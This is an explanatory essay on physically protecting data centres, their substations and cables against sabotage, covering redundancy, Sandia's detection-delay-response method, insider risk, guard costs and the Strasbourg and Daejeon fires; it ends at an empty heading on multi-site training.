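# Guarding a few sites or many: physical protection of data centres, their power and their cables against sabotage

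## Sabotage, and the parts of a computing system it can reach

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need to run. Banks, hospitals, government departments and the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them. At the end of 2025 the United States had between 4,000 and 5,000 and the European Union more than 2,000, according to Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks*, an article for corporate lawyers. Physical protection includes fences, guards and locks, as well as spare equipment, police work and the defence of the outside substations and cables that serve the building. Nobody has the money to guard all of this well, so an owner or a government has to choose between putting most of the budget into a few sites and spreading it over many. The better choice depends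 on what attackers can reach, how many places they can strike at once and how much stops working when each is hit.

Sabotage is deliberate physical damage or disruption meant to stop a system working. It differs from theft in its purpose, because a thief who cuts out copper cable to sell may black out a building, but his aim is to get the metal. An accident, such as a digger cutting through a fibre duct, can do the same damage unintentionally. In a purely digital attack, the attacker works through the network without going near the machinery. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of threats to AI data centres by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, gives an example of such an attack. In 2024, hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have destroyed a data centre used by Russian military and energy organisations.

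An intruder who reaches the cooling controls over the network could physically damage processors by making them overheat, as Mondaq points out. This still counts as a digital attack, because fences and guards cannot stop it.

These distinctions matter for spending on protection. Storms and diggers hit things regardless of their value, and thieves go where metal is easy to carry off. A saboteur looks for the part whose loss does the most harm for the least effort, and can look for another once the owner has fortified that one.

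### From the substation to the server

A large data centre draws power from the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. If the grid supply fails, batteries carry the load, usually for a few minutes, until diesel generators start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the chillers, pumps and fans have to run whenever the servers do. Data travel through optical fibre, which enters the building at one or more points and runs on to telephone exchanges, other data centres and, for overseas traffic, submarine cables.

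The batteries, generators, chillers and fibre entry normally sit inside the operator's fence, though generators and chillers often stand in the open beside the building. Most of the rest lies outside. A utility usually owns the substation and the lines that feed it, and telecoms companies own the fibre routes. Fuel comes by lorry, and water often comes from the town. The American Security Project estimates that a medium-sized cooling system uses about 110 million gallons (some 416 million litres) of water a year, and notes that municipal utilities and rural cooperatives run most of the water systems that supply the big clusters.

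A site can have excellent security and still depend on a substation or fibre route several miles away that has no comparable protection. Barnett and Wilson, two directors at the British security consultancy Toro Solutions, make this point. They sell security reviews, but ownership patterns support their argument, because a data-centre company cannot simply post guards at a substation that belongs to someone else. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that some operators now build their own substations, which gives them control over one more part of the system.

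Without spares, such a chain is a weakest-link system, which fails when any one part fails. Doubling the guard on the server hall will not keep the servers running if the building loses its cooling.

### Redundancy and availability zones

Engineers deal with weak links by adding redundancy, spare capacity that can take over when a part fails. They write N for the equipment needed to carry the full load. A hall that needs four chillers has five under N+1 and eight, in two separate sets, under 2N. The American Security Project sets 2N or 2N+1 as the standard for a fully fault-tolerant data centre, and applies it to computing hardware as well as to power and cooling. Two complete sets form a best-shot system, meaning that it works as long as either set survives.

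The benefit of redundancy depends on the duplicates failing independently. If two power feeds are each out of service 1 per cent of the time (the figures here are invented) and fail independently, both are out together 0.01 per cent of the time. If both run through a single duct that is itself out of service 0.1 per cent of the time, the site loses power about 0.11 per cent of the time, eleven times as much, and the duct accounts for nearly all of it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that they had counted as independent. Barnett and Wilson warn operators to look for it, since two services drawn separately on a diagram may share a route or a supplier.

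This arithmetic understates the risk from sabotage, because the 1 per cent described accidents. An attacker who learns that the routes share a duct can break it deliberately. Even where the routes are separate, a group with enough people can attack both on the same night.

Operators can also keep the spare capacity in another building. An availability zone is one or more data centres in a cloud provider's region, built to fail independently of the region's other zones. A customer who runs a service in two zones can keep it running if one fails, provided the other has enough capacity and the switch-over, or failover, works. For events that could disable a whole region, the American Security Project also recommends geographic redundancy, with copies hundreds of miles apart.

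A company that loses a data centre cannot safely assume that failover will work or that it will find spare capacity elsewhere. Companies have had few real-world chances to practise failover, according to Bloomberg Government. The American Security Project puts data-centre availability at 1 per cent, so a company that has not reserved spare capacity in advance may find little to buy when it needs it.

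### Where the assets go and where the protection goes

Where to put computers and where to put guards are separate decisions, though discussions of "spreading the risk" often confuse them. Splitting a service between zones decides only where the computers go. Assets are dispersed when computing, power or cabling is placed at many locations, whatever protection each location has. Protection is concentrated when most of the security budget is spent on a few sites and the rest are lightly guarded or unguarded, and dispersed when the budget is spread over many. The table uses invented cases to illustrate the four combinations of asset placement and protection.

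| | Concentrated protection | Dispersed protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Assets in few places** | One AI training campus with a double fence and a large guard force; ordinary locks on the outlying substation and fibre huts | The same campus with a plainer fence and fewer guards; cameras and patrols at the substation and the fibre huts too |
| **Dispersed assets** | Forty small data centres, with most of the guards at the two that hold data kept nowhere else | Forty small data centres, each with the same fence, cameras and night guard |

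A company that moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right has changed two things at once, so if its losses then fall, it cannot tell which change was responsible. The costs also differ, because new sites need land, grid connections and duplicate machines, while a guard force can move within weeks. The bottom-left case looks inconsistent but may be sensible, because forty sites rarely matter equally and the owner may have two whose loss would be permanent.

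### Who attacks, and how many sites at once

How a security budget should be divided depends less on an attacker's ideology than on how many sites he can strike at once and whether guards can stop him.

An insider, such as an employee or a maintenance contractor, can usually reach only the site where he works. Guards are of limited use against someone who is allowed in, so the defence has to rely more on vetting and on supervising work near critical equipment. The American Security Project notes that no general federal rule in the United States requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. It also cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, but its reference is an IBM report on data breaches, which is poor evidence about sabotage.

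A lone activist can strike one site at a time, while an organised group can strike several on one day. Lubrano (2026) reports in *War Against Technology*, an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, that on 7 April 2026 incendiary devices went off at a research centre's building site in Pisa and at electrical facilities near three French towns, and that anarchist cells claimed both attacks. Lubrano sees lone actors and loose cells converging on similar targets, with some coordination but no single campaign behind them. Guards can stop both kinds of attacker, but a group free to choose among many sites can pick unguarded ones.

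State proxies are people whom a foreign government pays or directs while denying any connection. With that government's money and planning, they could strike sites in several countries at once, but each team would still be a handful of people on foot, whom guards can stop. None of the data-centre attacks described below has been confirmed as the work of state proxies. The American Security Project judges that a physical attack on an American data centre is more likely to come from US persons than from state-sponsored attackers.

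Armed forces can hit many sites within hours, and guards cannot stop a drone or a missile. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and people across the country had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Iranian drones had struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March of that year.

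Fences and guards are point protection, which covers a single site. Policing, intelligence and air defence are area protection, which covers many sites at once, including those whose owners have spent nothing on security. Air defence is the most obvious example, but area protection also decided the outcome of the oldest recorded case involving non-state attackers.

### The public record to late 2026

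In January 2021 a member of the public alerted the FBI to posts on a militia forum. The posts led agents to a Texan who wanted to destroy an Amazon data centre in Virginia, hoping to bring down about 70 per cent of the internet. Agents arrested him on 8 April, after an undercover colleague had given him inert devices, according to *FBI* (2021), an account of the charge in the local newspaper Loudoun Now. Infosecurity Magazine's *Texan Admits Data Center Bomb Plot* reported that he pleaded guilty two months later. The data centre was not damaged, and neither account gives its guards a role in stopping the plot.

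The next case came more than four years later, in November 2025, when an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, outside Paris. Lubrano records the arson but gives no figure for the damage. In January 2026 an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group that claimed the attack gave the electricity demand of AI data centres as one of its reasons.

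On 21 June 2026, an explosion and fire did $150,000 of damage at a utility's substation serving data centres in Mesa, Arizona. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of causing it. He suffered burns and called the emergency number himself. He faces five felony charges and a trial on 10 March, according to *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026), a report by the Phoenix radio station KJZZ. The report mentions no loss of service at any data centre.

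The same lists often include the shots fired in April 2026 at the home of an Indianapolis councillor, reportedly over a planned data centre, and the firebomb attack that month on the home of Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. Both were attacks on people, so neither fits the definition of sabotage.

The accounts of completed attacks concern a building site, a substation and a set of power cables. None describes a non-state attacker shutting down a working data centre or damaging one from within. Four cases are too few to prove that attackers prefer such targets, but they are consistent with Barnett and Wilson's warning about the parts outside the fence.

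The American Security Project goes further, stating that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at outdoor equipment such as data-centre generators. If true, this would be the most important entry in the record, because it would show a series of attacks on operators' own equipment. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed, however, because the study names no place, date or suspect and supports it only with a magazine article of 26 May 2026, citing no police statement or criminal charge. The Mesa case is the closest match, but it happened almost four weeks after the article appeared, and prosecutors have charged one man over damage to a utility's property.

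Official warnings can have equally little evidence behind them. In December 2025 a police intelligence centre in Philadelphia issued a bulletin warning that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, found that the bulletin was based largely on news reports and social media posts, including a Facebook meme, and that the centre acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans in the area.

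The true number of attacks is uncertain because American operators have no general duty to report them. Bloomberg Government notes that more than fifty state breach-notification laws, and federal rules such as those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, can force companies to disclose some security incidents. But a fire beside a generator might not expose anyone's data, so it might not trigger the breach-notification laws. The American Security Project says that operators rarely report physical intrusions to the authorities or the public. In the European Union, operators may have to report incidents under NIS2, the Union's cybersecurity directive, according to Mondaq. Researchers also lack a complete collection of attacks. Lubrano finds that existing terrorism databases file many attacks on technology under broader labels such as "anarchist" or "right-wing".

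If the real number of cases since 2021 were forty, ten times the public one, there would still have been fewer than one case over six years for every 150 of the more than 6,000 data centres in the United States and the European Union. On non-state attacks alone, it would be hard to justify a heavy guard at every site. However, this rough calculation does not account for the cost of a single loss, and Lubrano expects sabotage to continue and possibly escalate.

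People who work in data centres are more worried than these numbers suggest. The American Security Project reports that 61 per cent of respondents to a 2026 survey by AFCOM, their professional association, named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40 per cent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. Bloomberg Government describes the same year's survey differently, saying that more than half of respondents named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest risk to their infrastructure, a category that could include careless employees or hackers. The American Security Project also counts theft and espionage as physical attacks, so its 61 per cent figure does not measure fear of sabotage alone. The increase since 2024 is in the share of professionals who are worried, and does not show that attacks rose at the same rate.

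## How a single site is protected

An operator can buy fences, cameras, locks and guards without knowing whether together they would stop an intruder. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, devised a method for working this out. An early Sandia report describes models that the laboratory's staff developed with money from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors. The standard account is *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a textbook by Garcia, a member of Sandia's technical staff. The method grew out of nuclear security, but it applies to any building that an attacker has to enter on foot.

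### Detection, delay and response

A protection system has to detect an intruder, delay him and get guards to him in time to stop him. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (2007), a Sandia guide for companies planning new reactors, explains what each task involves.

A sensor system has detected an intruder only when the sensor has reacted, the signal has reached an alarm station, and an operator there has looked at the pictures and decided that the alarm is real. If the operator mistakes the intruder for a fox, detection has failed. Guards on patrol can also spot intruders, but according to the manual their chance of doing so is low, and electronic sensors backed by cameras are preferable.

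Foxes and other animals, wind and weather set off sensors far more often than intruders do. One remedy is to raise the alarm only when two different kinds of sensor react within a short interval. Whitehead and colleagues give the resulting rate of nuisance alarms as (T/60) × R₁ × R₂, where T is the interval in minutes and R₁ and R₂ are each sensor's nuisance alarms per hour. Two sensors that each produce one an hour, paired over one minute, produce a joint nuisance alarm once every 60 hours. The formula holds only if the two sensors react to different things. Requiring both to react also means missing more intruders. If each sensor detects an intruder 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both detect him only 81 per cent of the time.

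Delay is the time an intruder needs to get through the remaining barriers and do the damage. It counts only from the moment of detection, because no guards are sent before then. A wall that takes twenty minutes to breach gives the guards no extra time if the first sensor is behind it. Barriers also have to be similarly strong, since a costly vault door is wasted if an intruder can easily break through the wall around it. According to the manual, barriers close to the equipment are usually the best value, provided they do not also delay the guards.

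The response time runs from the confirmed alarm until enough properly equipped guards reach the intruder. Guards have less time to stop a saboteur than a thief, because a thief still has to get out with what he has taken.

The early Sandia report counted deterrence as a fourth function. Whitehead and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it is almost impossible to measure, and Garcia gives it little value in securing an asset, according to an interview with her in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013). The data-centre industry is more inclined to credit its security with deterring attacks. The trade magazine Mission Critical counts only five reported cases of sabotage or equipment theft at data centres between 2006 and 2016, and quotes researchers at the Uptime Institute, an industry body, who call a lack of incidents "a sign of success". Whitehead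 and colleagues regard that inference as a mistake, because a site may have escaped attack either by deterring attackers or by never interesting them. A visible fence probably does deter casual trespassers, but an owner who relies on this cannot tell how much fencing is enough.

The owner also has to decide which equipment must survive, since it isn't possible to protect everything. Nuclear planners draw up "target sets", combinations of equipment whose joint loss would probably damage the reactor core. The guards succeed if they keep at least one item in every set working.

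The same reasoning applies to cooling. In a hall with one spare chiller, any two chillers form a target set. With two complete sets of chillers, the owner can put strong protection around one set and ordinary locks on the other. If an attacker destroys the lightly guarded set, the hall keeps running, but it has no spare until the repairs are done. Concentrating protection within a single site in this way works only because the owner has already paid for redundancy.

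### Calculating the chance of stopping an attack

The method expresses the strength of a site's protection as one number:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course for foreign specialists, defines interruption and neutralisation. Guards interrupt an attack if they arrive before the attacker has finished and in large enough numbers to make him stop and face them. They neutralise him if they then kill or capture him, or if he surrenders or flees. The probability of neutralisation is the probability of any of these outcomes once guards have interrupted the attack.

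To find the probability of interruption, an analyst follows the attacker's route inwards and estimates, at each layer, how much time the attacker would still need to finish after tripping the sensor there. The critical detection point is the last layer where this time is longer than the guards need to respond. If the attacker is first detected after that point, the guards will arrive too late. If the sensors work independently, the probability of interruption is one minus the chance that every sensor up to and including that point misses the attacker.

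A hypothetical data centre has three layers of protection. The fence detects an intruder with probability 0.5, with 9 minutes of delay remaining. The building door detects with probability 0.8, with 5 minutes remaining, and the server hall with probability 0.95, with 2 minutes remaining. Once the guards arrive, they defeat the intruder with probability 0.8.

| Response time | Layers that count | Probability of interruption | Effectiveness |
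|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | 0 | 0 |
| 6 minutes | Fence | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 4 minutes | Fence and door | 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 minutes | Fence, door and hall | 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.995 | 0.80 |

Cutting the response time from six minutes to four raises effectiveness from 0.40 to 0.72 without new sensors. Locked cages that delay the intruder by two more minutes inside the hall would achieve the same gain without changing the guards' response time. Detection at the door would then leave seven minutes, enough for a six-minute response. Whitehead and colleagues recommend such trades because strong barriers can replace additional guards. With a six-minute response, a better sensor in the hall would waste money, because even perfect detection there leaves only two minutes.

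The top row describes a site whose staff watch the screens and phone the police, who take ten minutes to arrive. Its cameras may help convict the attacker afterwards, but they will not protect the machines. In the bottom row, interruption is almost certain, but effectiveness has hardly changed because the guards still lose one fight in five.

The cut-offs in the table are sharper than they would be in practice. The calculation counts the door if the response takes 4.9 minutes but not if it takes 5.1, so a few seconds change the result from 0.72 to 0.40. Sandia has software that accounts for uncertainty by giving each time an average and a spread, and the manual advises planners to leave a margin.

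A real building also has several ways in, perhaps hundreds if an analyst counts every combination of doors, walls and ducts. The method scores the site by its worst route, assuming that the attacker will avoid sensors until the critical detection point and then move as fast as he can. Layers along the same route back each other up, but the routes form a weakest-link system, so money spent on the front entrance doesn't improve the score if the loading bay is worse.

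The probability of neutralisation is the least reliable part of the calculation. Whitehead and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard method for estimating it. Slides from the training course describe multiplying the two probabilities for a route as a "now-discredited" practice when the second comes from a crude computer model, though the course still uses the shortcut for teaching. Professional analysts write out a detailed attack scenario and test it in tabletop exercises, computer simulations and mock assaults. A score of 0.72 is a poor forecast of what would happen in a real attack, but the arithmetic still helps an owner compare two designs, because it shows which improvements cannot help.

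### The attacker a site has to defeat

All these numbers depend on who is attacking. A trained team gets through a door sooner than a vandal and is harder to beat once the guards arrive. A regulator can therefore set a design basis threat, which specifies the number, skill and equipment of the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat. American nuclear rules have included such descriptions since 1979, and the NRC says it reviews them regularly.

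The current version for reactors is in the *Purpose and scope* section of the nuclear security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. The operator must prepare for attackers who have military-style training and are willing to die. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The operator must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but the list does not include missiles or aircraft. The public text does not give the number of attackers, so outsiders cannot work out how large a guard force would be needed.

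A longer rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, sets out what operators must do about this threat. As of July 2026, every plant must have at least ten armed responders inside its protected area at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with their response. An intruder must have to pass at least two physical barriers to reach vital equipment. Perimeter sensors must detect an attempt to break through before it succeeds, and operators must test intrusion alarms at least once every seven days. Operators must also identify any equipment outside the protected area whose loss could contribute to a disaster, and allow for it in the plant's defence plan. A data-centre owner who depends on somebody else's substation has no comparable duty under the general industry standards.

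TIA-942, a standard from the American Telecommunications Industry Association, rates data centres from one to four and lists features for each rating, including locks, alarms and cameras. The European standard EN 50600 and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237, divide a building into areas with four classes of protection, from areas open to visitors to rooms open only to named staff who have a reason to be there. In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's adviser on physical security, publishes guidance that begins with the owner's assessment of the risks.

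| | US power reactors | General data-centre standards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker to defeat** | Fixed by the regulator | Left to the owner's risk assessment |
| **Guards** | At least ten armed responders at all times | No minimum armed force |
| **Layout** | At least two barriers in front of vital equipment | Zones that get stricter towards the computers |
| **Proof** | Regular tests, and demonstrations to the regulator on request | Audit or certification, where the owner or a customer wants it |
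| **Legal force** | Binding on every licence holder | Voluntary, unless a contract or national law says otherwise |

No security standard exists specifically for AI data centres, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report proposes one that would start from current best practice and rise in stages to a level that could resist a hostile state. It focuses mainly on hacking, tampered hardware and the theft of AI models, so a standard built on it might add little about fences and response times.

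Part of the gap between the two industries is reasonable. A damaged reactor can contaminate a region for decades, while a company can often move its computing elsewhere, so ten armed responders at every data centre would be excessive. The more serious gap is that a data centre can meet its standard without anyone having asked whether help would arrive in time. Even good security features will not interrupt an attack if the guards are ten minutes away. Barnett and Wilson also find in their consulting work that a site can do well against a recognised framework and look quite different to someone trying to get in. They advise operators to consider who might attack and why before looking at the controls. Britain classed its data infrastructure as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which makes those questions harder to avoid.

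*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (The Daily Record, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed changes to its security standards for power plants in June 2026, and that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, said these would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists. Because the rules may change, anyone using them as a model for data centres should check which version they are following.

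### Why much of the cost is fixed

A week has 168 hours and a full-time guard works about 40 of them, so staffing one post round the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If leave, sickness and training take eight weeks a year, the figure rises to about five.

On the same basis, the ten armed responders at a nuclear plant need 42 staff, without allowing for leave. The rule also requires someone on site at all times to direct the security force, and operators in two separate alarm stations. With one operator in each station, that makes 13 posts and about 55 staff, not counting those who search lorries or check visitors' passes.

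Few of these posts depend on how much equipment the site contains. Staff in an alarm station can monitor ten halls almost as easily as one. A larger site needs more fence, but a square site with four times the area needs only twice the length. But guards take longer to respond on a very large campus, which may need a second group of them.

The fixed cost of protection is what a site must spend before its security stops any serious attacker. For example, when guards are ten minutes away from the invented data centre, its fence, door sensors and cameras have a combined effectiveness of zero, and adding more cameras would not change that. These measures start to work only when the guards can arrive within nine minutes.

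Operators seldom publish what they spend on guards, so this estimate uses an assumed cost per job. If each of the 55 jobs costs $150,000 a year, including equipment and cover for leave, the force costs $8.25 million a year. At an AI campus that cost $10 billion to build and equip, that is less than 0.1 per cent of the investment each year. Campuses of that size are plausible in 2026, given that IAPS puts the investment plans of American operators at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At a $50 million data centre, the same force would cost 16.5 per cent of the investment each year, which no owner would pay. Such fixed costs favour guarding a few large sites over many small ones.

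A guard force can be affordable and still not be worth its cost. Suppose every attack would succeed without the force, the force would stop 72 per cent of attacks, and a successful attack would cost the owner $1 billion. The force then pays for itself only if the yearly chance of an attack is above about 1.15 per cent. The chance for the average data centre is far lower, little more than 0.1 per cent even if attacks were ten times as common as the public record suggests. A heavy guard therefore makes sense only if the owner has reason to expect a much higher risk than average, or if the loss would run to the whole $10 billion. This may be the case for a famous AI campus, but almost certainly not for an ordinary data centre in a business park.

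Barriers cost less to run than guards, and they are cheapest to install during construction. IAPS finds that building security in from the start is simpler and less expensive than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to have it. Whitehead and colleagues give the same advice for reactors. An architect can put the equipment that must survive in one hardened structure with a single entrance, which leaves the guards fewer routes to cover. Barnett and Wilson add that the distance between vehicles and the building is much easier to get right during design. Owners of the many AI campuses now under construction are therefore fixing some of their guard costs for decades.

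### Insiders

The analysis so far assumes an attacker who starts outside the fence, but Whitehead and colleagues point out that an insider may start anywhere along the route. In the invented data centre, a technician with a pass for the server hall is already past the fence and the door. His presence would not set off the hall's sensors. Even if it did, only two minutes would remain, and the guards need four. The probability of interruption is therefore zero, compared with 0.72 for an outsider.

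When an insider helps outsiders, Sandia's course has the analyst lower the detection and delay figures that the insider could affect, or lengthen the response time. If his help cut the door's chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.2, the probability of interruption at a four-minute response would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and effectiveness from 0.72 to 0.48. For an insider acting alone, the course replaces the route calculation with worksheets on his knowledge, access and authority, because no simple formula covers someone who works at the site.

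Vetting is meant to keep such people out or to detect when they change. NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the American nuclear industry's trade body, lists background checks among the standard measures. The federal rule also requires operators to keep monitoring whether people with unescorted access are trustworthy and fit for duty. Plants consult shared industry lists so that they do not unknowingly admit someone currently barred from another plant. No general federal rule of this kind covers American data centres.

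Vetting can fail because a clean record is a poor guide to what someone will do next year. A two-person rule guards against such failures by forbidding anyone to be alone near critical equipment. Whitehead and colleagues count the second person as a form of detection, provided he has a reliable way of raising the alarm. The rule is expensive because a post that always needs two people takes 8.4 full-time staff instead of 4.2. Even at nuclear plants, federal rules require it throughout the vital areas only when there is a credible threat, although a stricter version applies to people handling certain plutonium-bearing fuel. A site can get some of the benefit more cheaply by building a similar check into its controls. At a nuclear plant, an operator in one alarm station cannot switch off a detection point without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other.

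Zoning limits the damage one person can do by giving staff access only to the areas they need. A network engineer's pass, for example, does not open the generator room. At a data centre with two complete sets of power or cooling equipment, zoning can also protect the redundancy. A technician allowed into both plant rooms could disable both sets, just as damage to a shared duct could. If the sets are in separate rooms with separate maintenance teams, a lone insider can disable only one, and the servers keep running on the other.

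Contractors make all these controls harder to apply. Barnett and Wilson note that security firms, engineers and equipment suppliers may have physical access to a site, detailed knowledge of it, or both. During construction and major upgrades, more contractors are on site, equipment moves in and out, and temporary access arrangements are common. If an operator starts vetting only when the site opens, it misses the months when the most outsiders could reach the cable routes and plant rooms.

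## What spreading computing over several sites gains and costs

An owner who cannot make one building safe enough can run the same work in several. How much this helps depends on how many of the buildings the work needs at once. Engineers call a system k-out-of-n if it has n parts and keeps working as long as at least k survive. The two extremes are the weakest-link system, where k equals n, and the best-shot system, where k equals one, both described earlier.

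An archive with a full copy at each of four sites is a best-shot system, since any surviving copy is enough to restore the others. A service that answers users, such as a search engine or a payment system, usually needs more than one site to survive, but not all of them. If each of four sites can carry half the peak traffic, two have to survive.

If one site stops during a conventional, synchronised training run for a large AI model, the other sites must wait until engineers restart the run without it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many steps. At each step, every site calculates an adjustment from its own share of the data, and no site can begin the next step until all the adjustments have been combined.

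A company may run all three kinds of work on the same four sites, so counting its sites is not enough to tell how well it would cope with losing one.

### Shared parts and chosen targets

Suppose that four sites each fail with probability 0.1 over a period too short for repairs, that they fail independently, and that a service needs at least two of them. The service stops if three or four sites fail. The probability that exactly three fail is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036, since any of the four could be the survivor. The probability that all four fail is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so the service stops with probability 0.0037.

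Now suppose that all four sites depend on one power supply, which fails with probability 0.02. The service works only if the supply holds and at least two sites survive, so the probability that it works is 0.98 × 0.9963, or about 0.976. The chance of failure rises to about 0.024, more than six times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the shared supply. This is a common-cause failure, like that of the shared duct at a single site, but on a larger scale.

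| Sites that must survive | Chance of failure, nothing shared | Chance of failure, shared supply | Computing to buy, as a multiple of the load | Sites an attacker must disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.344 | 0.357 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0037 | 0.024 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling the number of computers, which takes an owner from the third row to the fourth, reduces the chance of failure only from 0.024 to 0.020. Adding a second, independent power supply instead would reduce it to about 0.004.

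These sums again assume accidental failures, so they mislead when an attacker can target the shared supply or strike several sites at once. If there is a 0.01 chance that a group will disable three sites together, that alone is nearly three times the 0.0037 in the table. In March 2026, drones disabled two of Amazon's availability zones in the Gulf, although the company had built them to fail independently.

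The last column of the table is a better guide to sabotage than the probabilities. To stop a service that needs two of its four sites, an attacker has to disable three of them, or just the power supply if all four share one.

### Two fires

Two accidental fires show what can happen when many systems share a site. On 10 March 2021 a fire broke out at the Strasbourg campus of OVHcloud, a French cloud company that had four data centres side by side there. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, attributes the fire to equipment failure and says it knocked out about 3.6 million websites. It destroyed one data centre and damaged another. The two undamaged ones also went out of service because the whole campus had to go without power. Customers' servers there did not begin to return for more than a week. Customers who kept their only back-up on the same campus could lose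 both copies of their data.

A fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 stopped 647 systems, including the post office's and the mobile identity app. It began in a fifth-floor server room during work on lithium-ion batteries. The cooling for the computer rooms then failed and the government shut down the servers, according to Han (2025), in *Systems coming back online as Daejeon fire recovery process continues*. The fire did not directly damage 551 of the 647 systems, or 85 per cent.

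Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*, a news-agency report from two days later, gives a much higher count of 330 damaged systems, including 96 that the fire destroyed. Even by that count, almost half the systems that stopped were undamaged.

Officials later raised the number of affected systems to 709. After sixteen days they had restored 260, including 30 of the 40 they considered most essential, according to Sakshi Post's *36.7 per cent of online govt services restored after data centre fire*. Full recovery took 95 days.

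The recovery was slow partly because few systems had anywhere else to run. Only 54 of the 709 had a disaster-recovery system, and operators used seven of those, according to Kim Su-jin's Korean article on the state audit of the fire, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (2026). Of 690 back-ups, 237 were in the same room as the original. An online drive used by 125,000 officials had no back-up because it was built for large volumes at low performance. The government lost all 858 terabytes on it, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

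The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that state auditors put the total damage, including the cost to society, at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the data centre's own estimate of 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million). If the auditors are right, most of the loss came from interrupted services, which thicker walls would have done little to prevent once the fire had started inside.

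Security at the site may even have made the accident more likely. Before the fire, an official had turned away fire-safety inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. Yet the centre let in two unlicensed subcontractors to work on the batteries and did not check their qualifications. Investigators found no saboteur in Daejeon, but the failure to vet contractors would have made sabotage easier.

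### Paying for spare capacity

South Korea has since decided to give some systems more redundancy than others. It has sorted about 15,000 public information systems into four grades, with target recovery times of one hour, 3 to 12 hours, one to five days and three weeks, according to SBS's *국정자원 화재 1년…핵심 시스템 '1시간 내 복구' 체계 만든다*. Only the 76 systems in the top grade, about 0.5 per cent of the total, will have a duplicate ready to run at a second data centre, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

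This is a sensible way to spend limited money, provided the grades are right. SBS notes that some systems that people's lives and safety depended on had low grades at the time of the fire.

Running a system at two sites at once is the most expensive form of disaster recovery, because the owner pays for a second set of equipment and enough bandwidth to copy the data continuously. Even large Korean companies have hesitated over the price, according to ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화*. The cheap alternative is to carry tapes to another building, usually once a month, so a month of data can be lost. Tapes are still useful alongside a live second site, because a mistaken or malicious deletion can be copied to that site almost immediately, while last month's tape in a locked store keeps the old data. An industry source quoted in the article therefore goes too far in calling the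 combination an inefficient duplication.

Plans for duplication also have to compete for funding once the emergency has passed. A year after the Daejeon fire, 20 of the South Korean police's 25 important information systems had no separate disaster-recovery system, as Kim Ye-ji (2026) reports in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*. For several of them, including one that helps investigators analyse telephone fraud, the date given for action was "when the budget is secured".

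More sites can make spare capacity cheaper. To survive the loss of one of two sites, each must be able to carry the full load, so the owner has to buy 100 per cent more computing than the load requires. With five sites, 25 per cent more is enough, because the remaining four can share the lost site's work. The saving disappears if one event can take out several sites.

Even 25 per cent spare capacity is a lot for AI computing. The American Security Project finds that demand already exceeds supply, and that about 60 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly for lack of power. A company with idle processors gives up work it could have sold. It can reduce this loss by using the spare machines for jobs that can wait, such as experiments, and stopping those jobs when another site fails. Users then keep their service, but the experiments are delayed.

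### Training one model at several sites

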